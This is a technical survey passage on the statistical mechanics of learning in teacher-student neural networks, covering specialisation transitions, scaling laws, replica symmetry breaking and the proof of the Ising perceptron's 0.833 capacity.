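$$\sigma(z)=\mu_0+\mu_1z+\frac{\mu_2}{2}(z^2-1)+\sum_{\ell\ge3}\frac{\mu_\ell}{\ell!}\mathrm{He}_\ell(z),\qquad \mu_\ell=\mathbb E\,[\sigma(z)\,\mathrm{He}_\ell(z)] .$$

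If two standard Gaussian variables have correlation $q$, the average product of their $\ell$-th Hermite polynomials is $\ell!\,q^\ell$. The contribution of the $\ell$-th Hermite component of $\sigma$ therefore depends on the $\ell$-th power of an overlap.

For a ReLU unit, the linear part accounts for 73% of the output's variance, the quadratic part for 23%, and all higher parts combined for 3%. The function $\tanh(2z)$ is odd, so it has no quadratic part. Its linear part accounts for 84% of the variance and the higher parts for 16%.

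Summed over the hidden units, the parts put very different demands on the student:

- The linear part of the teacher is $\mu_1\,u\cdot x/\sqrt d$, with a single vector $u=\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_iv_iw_i^*$. It has $d$ unknown numbers, so order $d^2$ examples determine it completely.
- The quadratic part depends on the symmetric matrix $S=\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_iv_iw_i^*w_i^{*\top}$. It has $d(d+1)/2$ entries, about as many as there are examples, so the student can learn it gradually without knowing any single unit.
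- The cubic part depends on a three-way table with about $d^3/6$ separate entries. With 150 inputs that is 573,800 numbers, far more than the data can fix.

The student can learn the cubic and higher parts only by finding the individual weight vectors, which together contain just 11,250 weights. Until it finds them, these parts act like extra Gaussian noise on the labels.

### Quadratic units, whose weights stay hidden

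The case $\sigma(z)=z^2$ with equal readouts has no higher parts, and Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, solved it first. The output depends on the weights only through $S$, and many sets of weights give the same $S$. For two weight vectors $a$ and $b$, for instance,

$$(a\cdot x)^2+(b\cdot x)^2=\Big(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\cdot x\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\cdot x\Big)^2 .$$

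Any rotation that mixes the $K$ hidden units leaves the labels unchanged. With a Gaussian prior, all rotated versions of the teacher's weights are equally probable, so the student cannot recover the teacher's weight vectors from any amount of data. These versions form a continuous family, unlike the finite number of equivalent orderings in a narrow committee, and specialisation is impossible.

What remains is linear regression with a matrix as the unknown, because the label is a weighted sum of the entries of $S$. As in the single-layer case, the data as a whole are worth one noisy observation of the unknown. This time it is an observation of the whole matrix, $Y=\sqrt{x}\,S+\text{noise}$, where $x$ is the signal-to-noise ratio and the noise is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian numbers. Let $E(x)$ be the mean squared error of the best estimate of $S$ from $Y$. For labels without noise, the result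 of Maillard and colleagues is equivalent to

$$x\,E(x)=2\alpha,\qquad E(x)=\frac1x\left(1-\frac{4\pi^2}{3}\int\rho_x(y)^3\,dy\right),$$

where $\rho_x$ is the density of the eigenvalues of $Y$. The noiseless linear teacher obeyed the same kind of equation, $\hat q\,E=\alpha$ (with $\alpha=n/d$ there). The factor 2 appears because a symmetric matrix has only about $d^2/2$ free entries.

The equation also says when learning is perfect. At a very high signal-to-noise ratio, the error per free number in $S$ is proportional to $1/x$, so $x\,E(x)$ tends to twice the number of free numbers divided by $d^2$. Once $\alpha$ exceeds half of that limit, no finite $x$ solves the equation and the error is zero. The threshold is

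$$\alpha=\gamma-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\quad(\gamma\le1),\qquad \alpha=\frac12\quad(\gamma\ge1).$$

With 150 inputs and 75 units, $S$ has 8,475 free parameters. The network has 11,250 weights, and the other 2,775 degrees of freedom are rotations among the units, which never affect a label. The student predicts perfectly once it has about 0.75 examples per weight, without recovering any individual weight vector.

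Maillard and colleagues also built an algorithm, GAMP-RIE, that reaches the optimal error at every $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, so this network, unlike the sign committee, has no hard phase. GAMP-RIE alternates approximate message passing, which turns the labels into a noisy version of $S$, with a denoising step that keeps the eigenvectors of the noisy matrix and corrects its eigenvalues.

Plain gradient descent from random weights also does well on noiseless labels, fitting the training data with a test error about twice the optimum. Averaging the outputs of networks trained from different starting points brings the error very close to the optimum. A student drawn at random from the posterior would also have twice the optimal squared error. It is an open question why gradient descent should resemble such a random draw.

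Maillard and colleagues derived the formula for the error without a full proof. *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025) proves it for any width ratio except $\gamma=1$, provided the labels contain Gaussian noise added after the activation.

### Joining a matrix integral to the replica method

For a general activation, the student can learn $S$ as a matrix and also find the individual units. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, calculated the free entropy when both are possible. They assumed that the outputs of the teacher and of several posterior students on a new input are jointly Gaussian, and checked this numerically. The error then depends only on the covariance $C$ between the student's output and the teacher's.

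In principle, $C$ contains every power of every overlap between hidden units. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues assume that each student unit can align with at most one teacher unit, and they number the units so that matching ones have the same index. At the third power and above, only matching pairs then contribute. At the first power there is nothing to track, because the student knows the linear part exactly. Two kinds of order parameter survive:

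- $R$ is the normalised scalar product of the student's matrix $S$ with the teacher's. It collects all the small overlaps at the second power.
- $Q(v)$ is the overlap between matching units whose readout weight is $v$. It is zero unless the student has started to find those units.

In terms of these, with $\mu_0=0$,

$$C=\mu_1^2+\frac{\mu_2^2}{2}R+\mathbb E_v\big[v^2\,h(Q(v))\big],\qquad h(q)=\sum_{\ell\ge3}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}q^\ell .$$

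The matched student's squared error, not counting the label noise, is the variance of the teacher's output minus $C$.

The remaining difficulty is counting the students with a given $R$. In the standard calculation, an overlap is quadratic in the weights, so a Gaussian identity can handle it. But $S$ is already quadratic in the weights, so $R$ is of fourth order. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues therefore treat the matrix $S$ as the unknown. Its exact distribution for given $Q(v)$ is too complicated to use, so they replace it with the distribution $S$ would have with Gaussian weights, plus a coupling between students. They set the coupling strength $\tau$ so that the average product of two students' matrices is correct.

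The usual replica steps reduce the problem to estimating $S$ from a noisy observation $Y$. Computing the free entropy of this estimation problem requires averaging over all orientations of the eigenvectors of $S$ relative to those of $Y$. This average is the Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber integral from random matrix theory. It rarely has a usable formula for large matrices, but it does when $Y$ is $S$ plus Gaussian noise. Let $\iota(x)$ be the mutual information between $S$ and $Y$ at signal-to-noise ratio $x$, divided by $d^2$. Then $\iota(x)$ is a quarter of the area under the curve $E$ from 0 to $x$.

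The free entropy, here divided by $d^2$, is the extremum of

$$\alpha\,\Psi(C)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_v\!\Big[\psi(\hat Q(v))-\tfrac12Q(v)\hat Q(v)\Big]+\tfrac14\hat R\,(1+\gamma\bar v^2-R)-\big[\iota(\tau+\hat R)-\iota(\tau)\big],$$

where $\bar v$ is the average readout weight. The functions $\Psi$ and $\psi$ are those of the single-layer formula. The last bracket is new. A student that has partly found the units already knows something about $S$, as much as a noisy observation with signal-to-noise ratio $\tau$ would provide. The labels add $\hat R$ to this ratio, and the bracket counts only the extra information.

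The formula has no separate overlap for the readout weights. There are only $K$ of them, compared with $Kd$ other weights, so the optimal error for large $d$ is the same whether or not the student knows them in advance.

The formula's reliability depends on the activation. Without a quadratic part, the matrix terms vanish, and Barbier, Camilli and colleagues conjecture that the result is exact. With a quadratic part, replacing the distribution of $S$ may be an approximation. When they set $\sigma(z)=z^2$ and made the network narrower than about $d$, their equations selected a solution in which the student partly finds the units, which the rotation symmetry rules out. The two solutions differ by at most about 1% in free entropy, so numerical error in the matrix terms could also explain the wrong selection.

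### The universal and the specialised phase

With few examples, the best solution has $Q(v)=0$ for every $v$, and the student learns only the linear and quadratic parts. The prior for the hidden weights then drops out of the formula, so teachers with ±1 or Gaussian weights give the same error. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues call this the universal phase. For ReLU units with Gaussian weights, the error starts at 0.091 for very small $\alpha$ and falls as the student learns $S$, but it cannot go below 0.011, the variance of the higher parts. For $\tanh(2z)$ there is no matrix to learn, so the error stays at 0.103 throughout the phase.

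Above a critical $\alpha$ the student specialises and can use the higher parts. The transition is easiest to follow for $\tanh(2z)$ with equal readouts and Gaussian weights, where only one overlap $Q$ remains. Up to constants and a factor of two, the free entropy is

$$F(Q)=-\alpha\ln\!\big[\Delta+h(1)-h(Q)\big]+\gamma\,\big[Q+\ln(1-Q)\big].$$

The first term is the energetic part and the second is the entropic part. With half as many units as inputs ($\gamma=0.5$) and noise variance $\Delta=0.1$, $Q=0$ is the maximum up to $\alpha\approx1.76$, or 3.5 examples per weight. At that $\alpha$, the overlap jumps to about 0.83 and the error falls from 0.103 to about 0.055.

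Near $Q=0$, the energetic term raises the free entropy only by order $Q^3$, while the entropic term lowers it by order $Q^2$. The unspecialised solution therefore remains a local maximum however large $\alpha$ is, and nothing drives a student that starts there to specialise.

When readout weights differ in size, hidden units specialise at different values of $\alpha$. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues studied readout weights that take the values ±1.34 and ±0.45 equally often. For $\tanh(2z)$ at the same width and noise, the units with large readouts, which produce 90% of the output's variance, specialise at $\alpha\approx1$, and the others at $\alpha\approx5$. The second transition barely changes the error. Gaussian readouts vary continuously in size, and for them the theory predicts an infinite sequence of transitions, from the units with the strongest readouts to those with the weakest.

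### What sampling and training reach

To test the predictions, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues trained networks with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, and others with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units. They drew students from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that updates the weights by simulating the motion of a particle. When the sampler started at the teacher's weights, the students' errors closely followed the predicted specialised curves for both ReLU and $\tanh(2z)$.

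These runs show the error of the best student, but not that any training procedure finds such a student, because in practice training cannot start from the answer.

Two methods that were not initialised at the teacher's weights gave higher errors than the optimal student once that student had specialised. One was a random-feature model, which passes the inputs through fixed random units and trains only the readout. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues gave it 33,750 random features, three times as many as the teacher has weights, and chose its weight decay by cross-validation. Its error was still higher because it cannot adapt its features to the teacher's units. The other method, GAMP-RIE extended to general activations, followed the universal curve, as expected of an algorithm that uses only the eigenvalue statistics of $S$.

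From random weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo quickly reached the error of the universal solution and then stopped improving. With equal readouts or the four-valued ones, it eventually left this plateau and moved towards the specialised solution, but the waiting time grew exponentially with the input dimension $d$. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues estimated it as $e^{cd}$, where the constant $c$ is below 1 and depends on the activation. They extrapolated this from networks with at most a few hundred inputs and did not prove it. For ±1 hidden weights and discrete readouts, sampling specialised only when it started at the teacher's weights. For Gaussian readouts, the tests were inconclusive, and standard algorithms showed no clear sign of difficulty.

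ADAM, a widely used variant of stochastic gradient descent, also got stuck. On a ReLU teacher with equal readouts, its error levelled off at twice the universal error, which is what a single posterior sample from the unspecialised state would give. On a $\tanh(2z)$ teacher, it levelled off near the universal error. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that $\tanh(2z)$ has no quadratic part, so an unspecialised student only has to fit a linear function. Earlier work had shown that ordinary optimisers can do this optimally.

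In the unspecialised state, averaging the outputs of $s$ independent posterior samples gives $(1+1/s)$ times the universal error, so a single sample has twice that error. A student with 500 hidden units, trained with ADAM on a ReLU teacher with 100, reached about 1.2 times the universal error, as predicted for five averaged samples. It behaved as if it contained five separate copies of an unspecialised student, so the extra width removed most of the excess error but did not make the student specialise.

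### Deeper teachers

With two hidden layers, the student can learn some combinations of weights before it learns the weights themselves. One is the product $W_2W_1$ of the two layers' weight matrices, which acts on the input through the linear part of the first activation. The student can partly learn this product without knowing either factor, just as it can learn $S$ without knowing the units. The calculation therefore needs an overlap for the product as well as one for each layer.

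Barbier, Camilli and colleagues find that learning proceeds from the input layer towards the output. In their equations, the second layer's overlap can be non-zero only if the first layer's is. Units within a layer also learn at different rates. Even if all the readouts are equal, each first-layer unit affects the output through many second-layer weights, which add up to a Gaussian number that differs from unit to unit. The units with the largest sums are the easiest to learn.

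This variation helped one training method. For a normalised tanh teacher with equal readouts, at $\alpha=4$, the universal error is about 0.30. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from random weights reached an error of about 0.2, where the first layer had specialised and the second had not. In the theory, this intermediate state is a metastable solution. ADAM stayed at the universal error, and Barbier, Camilli and colleagues do not know why it fails to reach the lower-error state.

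For three or more layers, the theory covers only activations without linear or quadratic parts, which leaves specialisation as the only way to learn. All layers then specialise at the same $\alpha$, with the highest overlap in the first layer and the lowest in the last. Deeper teachers need more examples per layer and have a higher error at a given number of examples per layer. The sampling tests of these predictions used small networks, with 50 inputs and sometimes 30.

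### Learning the units one at a time

If the teacher's readouts differ widely, the network may have many units that are too weak to find with the available data. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, worked out which units a matched student can learn. They used a leave-one-out argument, in which they treated the uncertainty about all the other units as noise and calculated how well the student could find the remaining one. This argument reproduces the replica result for readouts of similar size and also covers readouts of any other pattern. The activation must have no quadratic part.

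Let $r_i=v_i/\sqrt K$, so that the squares of the $r_i$ add up to 1, and number the units from the strongest to the weakest. Unit $i$ has the signal-to-noise ratio

$$\mathrm{snr}_i=\frac{n}{d}\,\frac{r_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\sum_{i=1}^{K}r_i^2\,\big[h(1)-h(q_i)\big],$$

and its overlap $q_i$ is the value of $q$ that maximises $\mathrm{snr}_i\,h(q)+q+\ln(1-q)$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the matched student's squared error, so whatever the student has not learned about the other units adds to the label noise $\Delta$.

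For small $q$, the gain is again cubic and the penalty quadratic, so a unit's overlap stays at zero until its signal-to-noise ratio reaches a threshold, then jumps. For $\tanh(2z)$, the formula gives a threshold of about 19.3 and an overlap of about 0.75 just after the jump. As $n$ grows, the units cross the threshold one after another, and the error falls in a series of small drops. Nguyen and Barbier call the number of units above the threshold the effective width $k_c$.

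Suppose the teacher has 200 inputs, 100 hidden units and noise variance 0.01, and its readouts fall off as $1/i$. With 40,000 examples, or two per weight, the student can learn only about 20 of the 100 units. The other 80 contribute so little to the output that they effectively act as noise.

The error has a part from each group. A learned unit has $d$ weights to estimate from $n$ examples and contributes an error of order $d/n$. An unlearned unit contributes an error of order $r_i^2$, since the student misses its output entirely. Together,

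$$\varepsilon\sim\frac{k_c\,d}{n}+\sum_{i>k_c}r_i^2 ,$$

up to constant factors.

Power laws follow when the readouts decay as $r_i\propto i^{-b}$ with $b>1/2$. Unit $i$ is learnable when $i^{-2b}$ exceeds a constant times $d/n$, so $k_c$ grows as $(n/d)^{1/(2b)}$. The sum over the unlearned units is then of the same order as the other term, and the error is of order $k_c\,d/n$:

- While some units are still unlearned, which holds for $n$ well below $K^{2b}d$, the error falls as $n^{1/(2b)-1}$.
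- Once all units are learned, $k_c=K$ and the error falls as $1/n$.

For $b=1$ the first law is $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the error takes four times as much data while there are new units to find, and twice as much afterwards. Extra data reduces the error more slowly at first because some of it goes into estimating the newly found units. Nguyen and Barbier note that earlier analyses of narrower networks gave the same exponents, including for activations with a quadratic part.

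When $n$ is proportional to $d^2$, the way the error scales with network size also depends on the readouts. The table gives the order of magnitude for large $d$.

| Readout weights | Error | Learnable units $k_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| All of similar size | constant | $d$ |
| Power law, $b<1/2$ | constant | $d$ |
| Power law, $b=1/2$ | $\ln\ln d/\ln d$ | $d/\ln d$ |
| Power law, $b>1/2$ | $d^{1/(2b)-1}$ | $d^{1/(2b)}$ |
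| Exponential decay | $\ln d/d$ | $\ln d$ |
| Only a few non-zero | $1/d$ | constant |

Nguyen and Barbier found that the predicted overlaps and errors agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs on networks with 200 inputs and 100 units. The sampler started with the $k_c$ strongest units at the teacher's weights and the others at random, so the runs confirm how accurately the student recovers the units it learns but do not test the predicted value of $k_c$.

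Training with ADAM is a more independent check. In the example with readouts falling as $1/i$, at two examples per weight, a narrower student had a lower test error than one with all 100 units, because the wide student used its spare units to fit noise. A student narrower than $k_c$ has fewer units than are learnable, and its error falls with its width $K_s$ as $K_s^{1-2b}$. Students of about the predicted effective width followed both power laws in $n$, with errors somewhat above the optimum. At large $n$ the weakest units, about 5% of the total, remained unlearned, which made the final decay slower than $1/n$. Nguyen and Barbier could not tell whether this was due to a computational barrier or to their training settings.

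These results are consistent with the long plateaus in the experiments of Barbier, Camilli and colleagues. When the readouts are equal, a whole population of units must specialise together, which ADAM did not achieve in a reasonable time. When the readouts have a steep hierarchy, ADAM can learn the strong units first. Nguyen and Barbier suggest, without proof, that ADAM learns each unit separately, at a threshold higher than the optimal one by a constant factor, which would leave the exponents unchanged.

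A second hidden layer changes the power laws. Nguyen and Barbier extended the replica formula for two layers, with $K_1$ and $K_2$ units, to readouts of any pattern and to activations without linear or quadratic parts. With such activations, neither layer can be learned without the other, because the second layer receives no usable signal until the student knows something about the first. The student can learn nothing until $n$ reaches order $K_1d$, the number of first-layer weights, when it learns the first layer and the strongest second-layer units in a single jump.

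Above the jump, the error is of order $K_1d/n$ regardless of the readouts, because the first layer has to be learned as a whole and its $K_1d$ weights contribute at least as much error, up to a constant factor, as all the second-layer units together. A hierarchy in the readouts still determines how many second-layer units can be learned, and this number grows as $(n/K_1)^{1/(2b)}$ until it reaches $K_2$. Sampling runs with 100 inputs and 100 units in each layer, again started from the teacher's first layer and its strongest second-layer units, matched the predicted error.

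## Students that do not match their teacher, and replica symmetry breaking

Most trained networks are not matched students, because they minimise a loss and often assume the wrong amount of label noise or differ in size from the network that produced the labels. The Nishimori identity fails for them, so the overlaps $m$ and $q$ take different values. With real-valued weights, training also determines a third number, the student's squared length per weight, $r=\frac1d\sum_i w_i^2$.

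### Loss minimisation as a limit

Consider a student that minimises

$$L(w)=\sum_{\mu=1}^{n}\ell\!\left(y^\mu,\frac{w\cdot x^\mu}{\sqrt d}\right)+\frac\lambda2\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. As before, the calculation uses the Gibbs distribution, here proportional to $e^{-\beta L(w)}$, and lets $\beta$ go to infinity. If the loss has a single minimum, all the sampled students converge to it. Two of them then become the same vector, so their overlap $q$ approaches the squared length $r$.

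The difference $r-q$ is the variance of a weight across sampled students. Near the bottom of a smooth valley this variance shrinks as $1/\beta$, so the product $\beta(r-q)$ tends to a finite number $V$. Loureiro shows that the equations for the trained student contain $m$, $q$, $V$ and their conjugates. Setting $r=q$ from the start would drop $V$ from these equations.

$V$ measures how easily the student's output on one input can change. Let $\omega$ be the output that the student would give on a training input if it had been trained without that example. Once the example is in the training set, the output becomes the value of $z$ that minimises

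$$\ell(y,z)+\frac{(z-\omega)^2}{2V}.$$

The second term is the extra loss on all the other examples when the output moves from $\omega$ to $z$. For the squared loss $\ell=\frac12(y-z)^2$, the minimum is at $z=\omega+\frac{V}{1+V}(y-\omega)$, so training on an example divides its residual $y-\omega$ by $1+V$. Before the student trains on an example, its residual behaves like the residual on a new example, so the mean squared training error is the test error on noisy labels divided by $(1+V)^2$.

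### Least squares and the matched penalty

The linear teacher with Gaussian weights and noise variance $\Delta$ again allows a solution on paper. With squared loss, Loureiro's equations for inputs with independent components reduce to

$$V\left(\lambda+\frac{\alpha}{1+V}\right)=1,\qquad m=\frac{\alpha V}{1+V},\qquad A=\frac{\alpha V^2}{(1+V)^2},$$

and the mean squared error on the teacher's noiseless output is

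$$E=1-2m+r=(1-m)^2+A\,(E+\Delta).$$

The first part of the error comes from learning too little of the teacher's vector, and the second from noise that the student has fitted. This second part contains $E$ because the student's errors on other weights disturb its estimate of each weight in the same way as label noise. Solving for $E$ divides the remaining terms by $1-A$, so the error grows without limit as $A$ approaches 1.

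Unregularised least squares is the limit $\lambda\to0$. With more examples than weights it gives $V=1/(\alpha-1)$, $m=1$ and $A=1/\alpha$. With fewer, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the limit picks the shortest, for which $m=\alpha$ and $A=\alpha$. The errors are

$$E=1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha\Delta}{1-\alpha}\quad(\alpha<1),\qquad E=\frac{\Delta}{\alpha-1}\quad(\alpha>1).$$

The table uses $\Delta=0.5$, as in the matched calculation.

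| Examples per weight | Squared length $r$, least squares | Error, least squares | Optimal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.707 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.281 |

At half an example per weight, least squares does no better than always predicting zero. It has learned something, since its weight vector lies at an angle of 60 degrees to the teacher's, but the vector is too long, and halving it would reduce the error to 0.75. At one example per weight there are as many equations as unknowns. The single solution fits the noise exactly, which requires enormous weights because some combinations of weights barely affect any training output. At two examples per weight $V=1$, so the training error is 0.25 while the error on new noisy labels is 1.0.

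Weight decay with $\lambda=\Delta$ recovers the optimum at every $\alpha$. For a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the exponent of the posterior is $-L(w)/\Delta$, where $L$ includes this penalty. The posterior is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, and the student that minimises the loss is the posterior average. At one example per weight, the equations give $V=1$ and $m=r=0.5$, which restores the equality required by the Nishimori identity.

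A student that knows the model but assumes the wrong noise variance uses that value as its penalty. With one example per weight and a true variance of 0.5, assuming 0.05 gives an error of 1.0, twice the optimum, while assuming 5 gives 0.76. Underestimating the noise variance by a factor of ten is worse here than overestimating it by the same factor.

### When sampled students fall into groups

So far every pair of sampled students has had the same overlap. For a mismatched student this can fail, which physicists call replica symmetry breaking. *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta, 2026) describes the possibilities through the probability distribution of the overlap between two students drawn from the same Gibbs distribution. With replica symmetry, the distribution is a single spike at $q$. With one step of symmetry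 breaking, the students form groups, and two students have overlap $q_1$ if they are in the same group and a smaller overlap $q_0$ otherwise. With full breaking, the groups divide endlessly into smaller subgroups, and the overlap takes a continuous range of values.

Convex losses rule out such groups. If $L$ is convex, the Gibbs probability at the midpoint between two weight vectors is at least the geometric mean of their probabilities, so an improbable region cannot separate two probable ones. Loureiro and co-authors proved the replica-symmetric formula for convex losses in 2021. Replica symmetry therefore holds for linear regression, logistic regression and the maximum-margin perceptron. Losses that count training errors and the losses of networks with hidden layers are not convex, and neither is any problem with ±1 weights. Replica symmetry may still hold in these cases, but it needs checking.

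### The stability test

The usual check bears the names of de Almeida and Thouless. The symmetric solution is an extremum among overlap matrices whose pairs are all alike, and the test determines whether small differences between pairs would grow. We can follow the same question through one iteration of message passing. Take two sets of estimates for the weights that differ by tiny random amounts. The difference changes the prediction $\omega$ for each example, then the pull $g$ that each label exerts, and finally the estimates. One round multiplies the mean squared difference by

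$$A=\alpha\;\overline{\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\omega}\right)^{2}}\;\;\overline{\big(\text{variance of a weight}\big)^{2}},$$

where the bars are averages over examples and over weights, and the variance of a weight is taken over sampled students. If $A<1$ the difference dies out and the symmetric solution is stable. If $A>1$ it grows, and the symmetric solution is wrong.

For squared loss with $\beta\to\infty$, this factor is the $A$ that appeared in the error. For least squares, $A$ equals $\alpha$ below one example per weight and $1/\alpha$ above it, so it reaches 1 only at $\alpha=1$, where the error diverges. With the matched penalty and $\Delta=0.5$, $A$ is 1/4 at one example per weight. For a spherical perceptron that must fit random labels, $A$ reaches 1 at two labels per weight, which is the perceptron's capacity.

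The test is local, so it detects when the symmetric solution splits gradually but not when a distant solution has become the correct one. It misses the distant solution in the binary perceptron with random labels.

### Storing random labels

For the storage problem, where the labels are random and $m=0$, Lucibello and Malatesta obtain the symmetric entropy by dropping the teacher from the matched formula:

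$$\phi=\operatorname*{extr}_{q,\hat q}\left[-\frac{\hat q(1-q)}2+\int Dz\,\ln\!\big[2\cosh(\sqrt{\hat q}\,z)\big]+\alpha\int Dz\,\ln\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}\,z\right)\right].$$

As the number of labels grows, the solutions move closer together. For spherical weights, the capacity is the point where they merge, $q=1$. For ±1 weights, the same criterion gives a wrong answer. When $q$ is close to 1, the fixed-point equations become

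$$1-q\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\hat q}},\qquad \hat q\approx\frac{\alpha}{2(1-q)^2}.$$

Substituting the second into the first gives $1-q\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi\alpha}}(1-q)$, which requires $\alpha=4/\pi\approx1.27$. A perceptron with $d$ binary weights contains $d$ bits, so it cannot store $1.27d$ random bits.

The entropy shows the error before the stability test does. It falls to zero at 0.833 labels per weight and is negative beyond that, which is impossible for the logarithm of a number of solutions. At 0.833, $q=0.564$, so two typical solutions still differ in 21.8% of their weights when the solutions disappear. The factor $A$ in the stability test is only about 0.54 there, and it does not reach 1 until slightly more than one label per weight.

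Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, found the correct solution by breaking the symmetry once. In the replica calculation, this means dividing the $s$ copies into groups of $p$. Copies in the same group have overlap $q_1$ and the others have overlap $q_0$. When $s$ goes to zero, $p$ becomes a number between 0 and 1, the probability that two sampled students belong to different groups. The free entropy is the extremum of

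$$-\frac{\hat q_1}{2}\big[1-(1-p)q_1\big]+\frac p2\,q_0\hat q_0+\frac1p\int Dt\,\ln\!\int Dz\,\Big[2\cosh\!\big(\sqrt{\hat q_0}\,t+\sqrt{\hat q_1-\hat q_0}\,z\big)\Big]^p$$
$$+\frac{\alpha}{p}\int Dt\,\ln\!\int Dz\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{q_0}\,t+\sqrt{q_1-q_0}\,z}{\sqrt{1-q_1}}\right)^{\!p}.$$

The variable $t$ is common to all groups and $z$ differs from group to group. If $q_1=q_0$, $z$ drops out and the formula reduces to the symmetric one. *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron* (Franchini, Concetti and Bardella, 2026) gives the version for any number of steps, which nests the operation $\frac1p\ln\int Dz\,[\cdot]^p$ once per step with a different $p$ each time. The derivation avoids replicas by adding one weight and a few examples at a time.

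For the binary perceptron, the relevant solution has $q_1=1$ and $\hat q_1=\infty$, so each group is a single weight vector. In that limit the probability $\Phi(\cdot)^p$ becomes 0 or 1, and the whole expression simplifies to

$$\phi_{\rm one\text{-}step}=\frac{\phi_{\rm sym}}{p},$$

where $\phi_{\rm sym}$ is the symmetric formula. Its derivative with respect to $p$ vanishes only if $\phi_{\rm sym}=0$. The capacity is therefore the point where the symmetric entropy vanishes, 0.833, which Krauth and Mézard found to agree with the numerical results of the time. *Capacity of neural networks with discrete synaptic couplings* extended this criterion to weights restricted to 0 and 1 and to weights with several evenly spaced values.

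Below 0.833, $p$ equals 1. There are exponentially many solutions and each forms its own group, so two sampled students are almost never in the same group. Almost every pair therefore has overlap $q_0$, and the symmetric formula gives the right entropy even though the solutions are isolated.

Above 0.833, no student fits all the labels. We can allow errors by weighting each one by a factor of $e^{-\beta}$, which replaces $\phi_{\rm sym}$ with its value at the inverse temperature $p\beta$. The extremum over $p$ now fixes $p\beta$ at the value $\beta_c$ where the symmetric entropy vanishes. Raising $\beta$ beyond $\beta_c$ lowers $p$ but leaves the number of training errors unchanged. The students are frozen in the few weight vectors with the fewest errors, and the symmetric formula at $\beta_c$ gives that number of errors.

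### Proving the value 0.833

The proof was missing for 35 years. The annealed calculation gives only an upper bound of one label per weight on the capacity. Kim and Roche, and separately Talagrand, could prove only that the capacity lies between a number slightly above zero and a number slightly below one. In 2024, Altschuler and Tikhomirov lowered the upper bound to 0.847.

*Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) explains what goes wrong with averages over datasets. The average of all solutions, their centre, is far from zero and depends on the dataset. Rare datasets whose centre lies in an unusual place dominate both $\mathbb E Z$ and $\mathbb E Z^2$. The remedy is to fix the centre first and then count solutions.

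The Thouless–Anderson–Palmer (TAP) equations describe the centre. Their unknowns are the average of every weight and one number per example, and AMP solves the equations by iteration. For fixed values of the unknowns, the equations are linear in the inputs, so inputs that satisfy them are still Gaussian, and one can still calculate the expected number of solutions.

Jian Ding and Nike Sun proved in this way that 0.833 is a lower bound, assuming a numerical condition. They ran AMP for a fixed number of iterations, conditioned on everything it had computed, and counted only solutions with prescribed overlaps with its estimates. This restriction is allowed because the existence of any solution is enough for a lower bound. The ratio $\mathbb E Z^2/(\mathbb E Z)^2$ for the restricted count stays bounded if a certain function of one variable has its maximum at zero. Their argument shows that solutions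 exist with a probability that does not vanish, and theorems by Xu and by Nakajima and Sun raise this probability to one in the limit.

An upper bound has to account for every solution, so Huang chose the centre first and then drew inputs that satisfy the TAP equations for it. In this artificial model, the expected number of solutions depends on a function of two variables. If that function is never positive, solutions vanish above 0.833. Huang then proved that an event with exponentially small probability in the artificial model is also exponentially unlikely for ordinary random inputs. The hardest part was showing that the TAP equations have, on average, essentially one solution in the relevant region, because otherwise a single dataset could correspond to many centres and the comparison would fail.

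Both theorems thus depended on conditions about the maximum of an explicit function, which ordinary numerical computation supported but did not prove. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, proved both conditions in July 2026 with interval arithmetic, in which every computed number is a range certain to contain the true value. Huang's condition was difficult because it covers an infinite plane, on which the function rises back towards zero far from the origin, and because the maximum is exactly zero, so no range around it can have a definite sign.

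Shmalo handled the first difficulty by changing to variables that vary over a bounded region. His programs covered the region with about 3,300 cells and certified that the function is negative on each. Around the maximum, they instead certified that an upper bound on the function is concave along every ray leaving that point. Since this bound has zero value and zero slope at the maximum, the function cannot be positive nearby. The programs also show that the capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. The result holds for Gaussian inputs and for the ±1 inputs of the 1989 paper.

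Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of this work during long unattended sessions to settle the conditions. They also found that some constants in an early version of Ding and Sun's paper did not hold, and repaired that step.

### Isolated solutions at every number of labels

The picture of single-vector groups also has a proof now. Earlier theorems on isolation covered only symmetric versions of the perceptron, but in October 2026 Gong and Li proved isolation for the ordinary perceptron with random labels, at every $\alpha>0$, in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. With probability at least $1-e^{-c\sqrt d}$, all but a fraction $e^{-c\sqrt d}$ of the solutions have no other solution within $\delta d$ sign flips, where the positive constants $c$ and $\delta$ depend on $\alpha$.

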